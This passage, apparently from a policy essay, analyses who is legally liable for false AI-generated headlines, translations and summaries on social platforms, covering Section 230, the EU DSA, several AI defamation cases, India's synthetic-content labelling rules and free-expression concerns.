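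Meta and Google present marking AI content as something they already do. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Reinisch (2026) cited Meta's labels and a research tool that checks whether Meta AI made an image. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) cited Google's work on C2PA and its SynthID watermark.

Meta argued that a growing number of labels and disclosures could end up "overwhelming people", in a statement quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land. This objection has some merit, because vague warnings can make readers doubt accurate posts. But it is stronger against a generic notice under every post than against a notice on an unreviewed headline about a war.

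### Who answers for a false summary

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects a platform from being treated as the publisher of information someone else provided. If a user falsely accuses a minister of taking a bribe, the minister can sue the user but usually not the platform.

The protection is much less certain when the platform's own model generates the accusation. The law treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. If Grok generates a bribery claim that appeared in no post, X can hardly argue that a user supplied it.

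Section 230 lists "digest" and "translate" among the things a protected service's software may do, but it protects the service only for information that came from somebody else. X would therefore have a better argument if Grok repeated or faithfully translated a user's false claim than if a mistranslation created a new one.

Four American cases show how people have tried to hold companies responsible for AI statements:

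| Case | What the AI stated | What the case is about |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | A radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement | Whether a false answer to one journalist was defamation |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol | Whether Meta was responsible for its chatbot's claims |
| Starbuck v. Google | Starbuck had committed sexual assault | Whether Google was responsible for its models' claims |
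| Wolf River v. Google | Minnesota's attorney general was suing a solar company, Wolf River Electric | Whether a false AI Overview cost the company business |

A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in the Walters case in May 2025. The journalist who received ChatGPT's answer had not believed it, ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could be wrong, and Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The court did not decide whether Section 230 protects AI-generated text. Its reasoning may not help a platform whose readers believe a headline, especially if the warning is in small print they never see.

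Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025. They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. The settlement did not decide any legal question. Starbuck sued Google in October, and Google asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck had not identified anyone misled by the statements. Such a claim would be easier to prove against a trending summary, because the platform knows how many people saw it.

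Wolf River's case is the closest to a false summary on a social platform, because Google showed the AI Overview to people who had searched for the company, not in a private conversation with a chatbot. Wolf River has asked for at least $110 million and alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of the overview. If it can prove this, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked.

In the United States, a public official who sues over a statement about official conduct must also show that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a rule the Supreme Court set in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. If software wrote the summary and nobody at the company read it, nobody there knew it was false. The official could argue that publishing unchecked AI text is itself reckless, but that is hard to prove against a company that tests its system.

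This rule could discourage human review, because if an employee approves a false headline despite doubts, the official can use that as evidence of fault. But if the official complains and the company leaves the headline up after seeing proof that it is false, the company can no longer claim that it did not know. A platform therefore needs a complaints channel for its own text that reaches a person quickly, to protect both itself and the official.

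Many of platforms' errors would not support a defamation suit. A false report that somebody has died does not usually damage their reputation, so Siddaramaiah would have had a weak case. Government agencies in the United States generally cannot sue for defamation, so the Department of Homeland Security could not sue over a false location.

In the EU, the DSA protects a host from liability for information that a user provided and asked it to store, as long as the host does not know that the information is illegal or acts quickly once it does. This protection does not cover a headline that Grok wrote, because no user provided it. Losing the protection does not by itself make X liable, because a claimant would still have to win under the defamation law of a member state.

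In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the developer of Grok, over a false statement Grok had posted on X about the funding of the campaign group Campact. The case suggests that a developer can be held legally responsible for false statements its chatbot posts. But the order was provisional and concerned a public reply by a chatbot with its own account. It did not decide who is legally responsible for a translation or a trending summary.

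### India's labelling rules and the dispute over Meta's protection

India's rules on synthetic content took effect on 20 February 2026. Large social platforms must ask users whether realistic audio, pictures or video are AI-made, use technical means to check the answers, and clearly label AI-made content. The rules do not cover routine editing or text on its own, so a false written translation or summary needs no label under them.

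A platform that knowingly ignores these duties can lose its legal protection from liability for users' posts. It faces no comparable penalty for putting an AI label on a genuine photograph, so companies have a reason to set a low threshold for labelling and accept more wrong labels.

The same rules cut the deadline for obeying a court or government takedown order from 36 hours to three. A lawyer who reads the language could check one order in that time, but a large batch of orders at night would leave little time for human review.

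After Facebook briefly removed Modi's video in July, unnamed government sources said they had told Meta that it was not an "intermediary" and that safe harbour did not apply, because the platform chooses who receives content, according to The Pioneer's *Meta CEO apologises for child abuse, deepfake content; errors in operating platform* (2026). Safe harbour is the Indian equivalent of Section 230's protection.

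The argument has some basis in Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act. One of its tests is that an intermediary must not choose who receives a transmission, or choose or change its contents. Any feed that recommends posts arguably chooses who receives them. If a court accepted this reading, almost every large platform, not only Meta, would become liable for its users' posts. The government's statement in a meeting does not settle the question.

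The DSA applies nearly the same condition only to companies that carry data from one place to another, such as internet providers, and not to hosts. A platform therefore does not lose its protection in the EU just by recommending posts.

The other half of the Indian test, about changing the content, seems more relevant to automatic text. When Facebook replaces a chief minister's sentence with a false translation, it changes what readers receive. A court could hold Meta responsible for the translation without making it liable for everything users post.

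### The free-expression objection

The pressure on Meta was political as well as legal. Sahoo (2026) reported in *Meta Apologises Over PM Modi Post Removal, Admits Paid Boost* that on 5 August a parliamentary panel gave Mark Zuckerberg three days to apologise for the removal of Modi's video, and threatened that Meta could otherwise lose its immunity and face prosecution. A company facing that threat has good reason to leave a prime minister's posts up, even when they break its rules, and may also remove criticism of the prime minister more readily.

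Courts have generally moved away from giving politicians special protection from criticism. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights held that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private people, and the American rule in *Sullivan* has a similar purpose. A law that gave ministers faster removal of content or stronger rights to sue than other citizens would reverse this principle.

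Correcting a platform's own text is different, because a correct translation of a minister's post doesn't stop anyone from speaking. But officials could try to use a right to correction against accurate text. The headline "Opposition Accuses Minister of Corruption" may be accurate even if the accusation is false, and the minister would still want it removed. The right should therefore cover only errors the platform added, such as a wrong translation or a resignation that never happened. Everyone should have this right, and complaints should be reviewed in order of likely harm, regardless of the complainant's office.

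The DSA's rules for "trusted flaggers" are a partial model for handling government requests to correct labels, translations and summaries. Trusted flaggers are expert organisations whose notices of illegal content get priority. They must publish a report on their notices every year, and they can lose the status if too many are inaccurate. Platforms could similarly publish every change that a government requests, with the old and new wording side by side. Journalists could then see whether a ministry had corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing.
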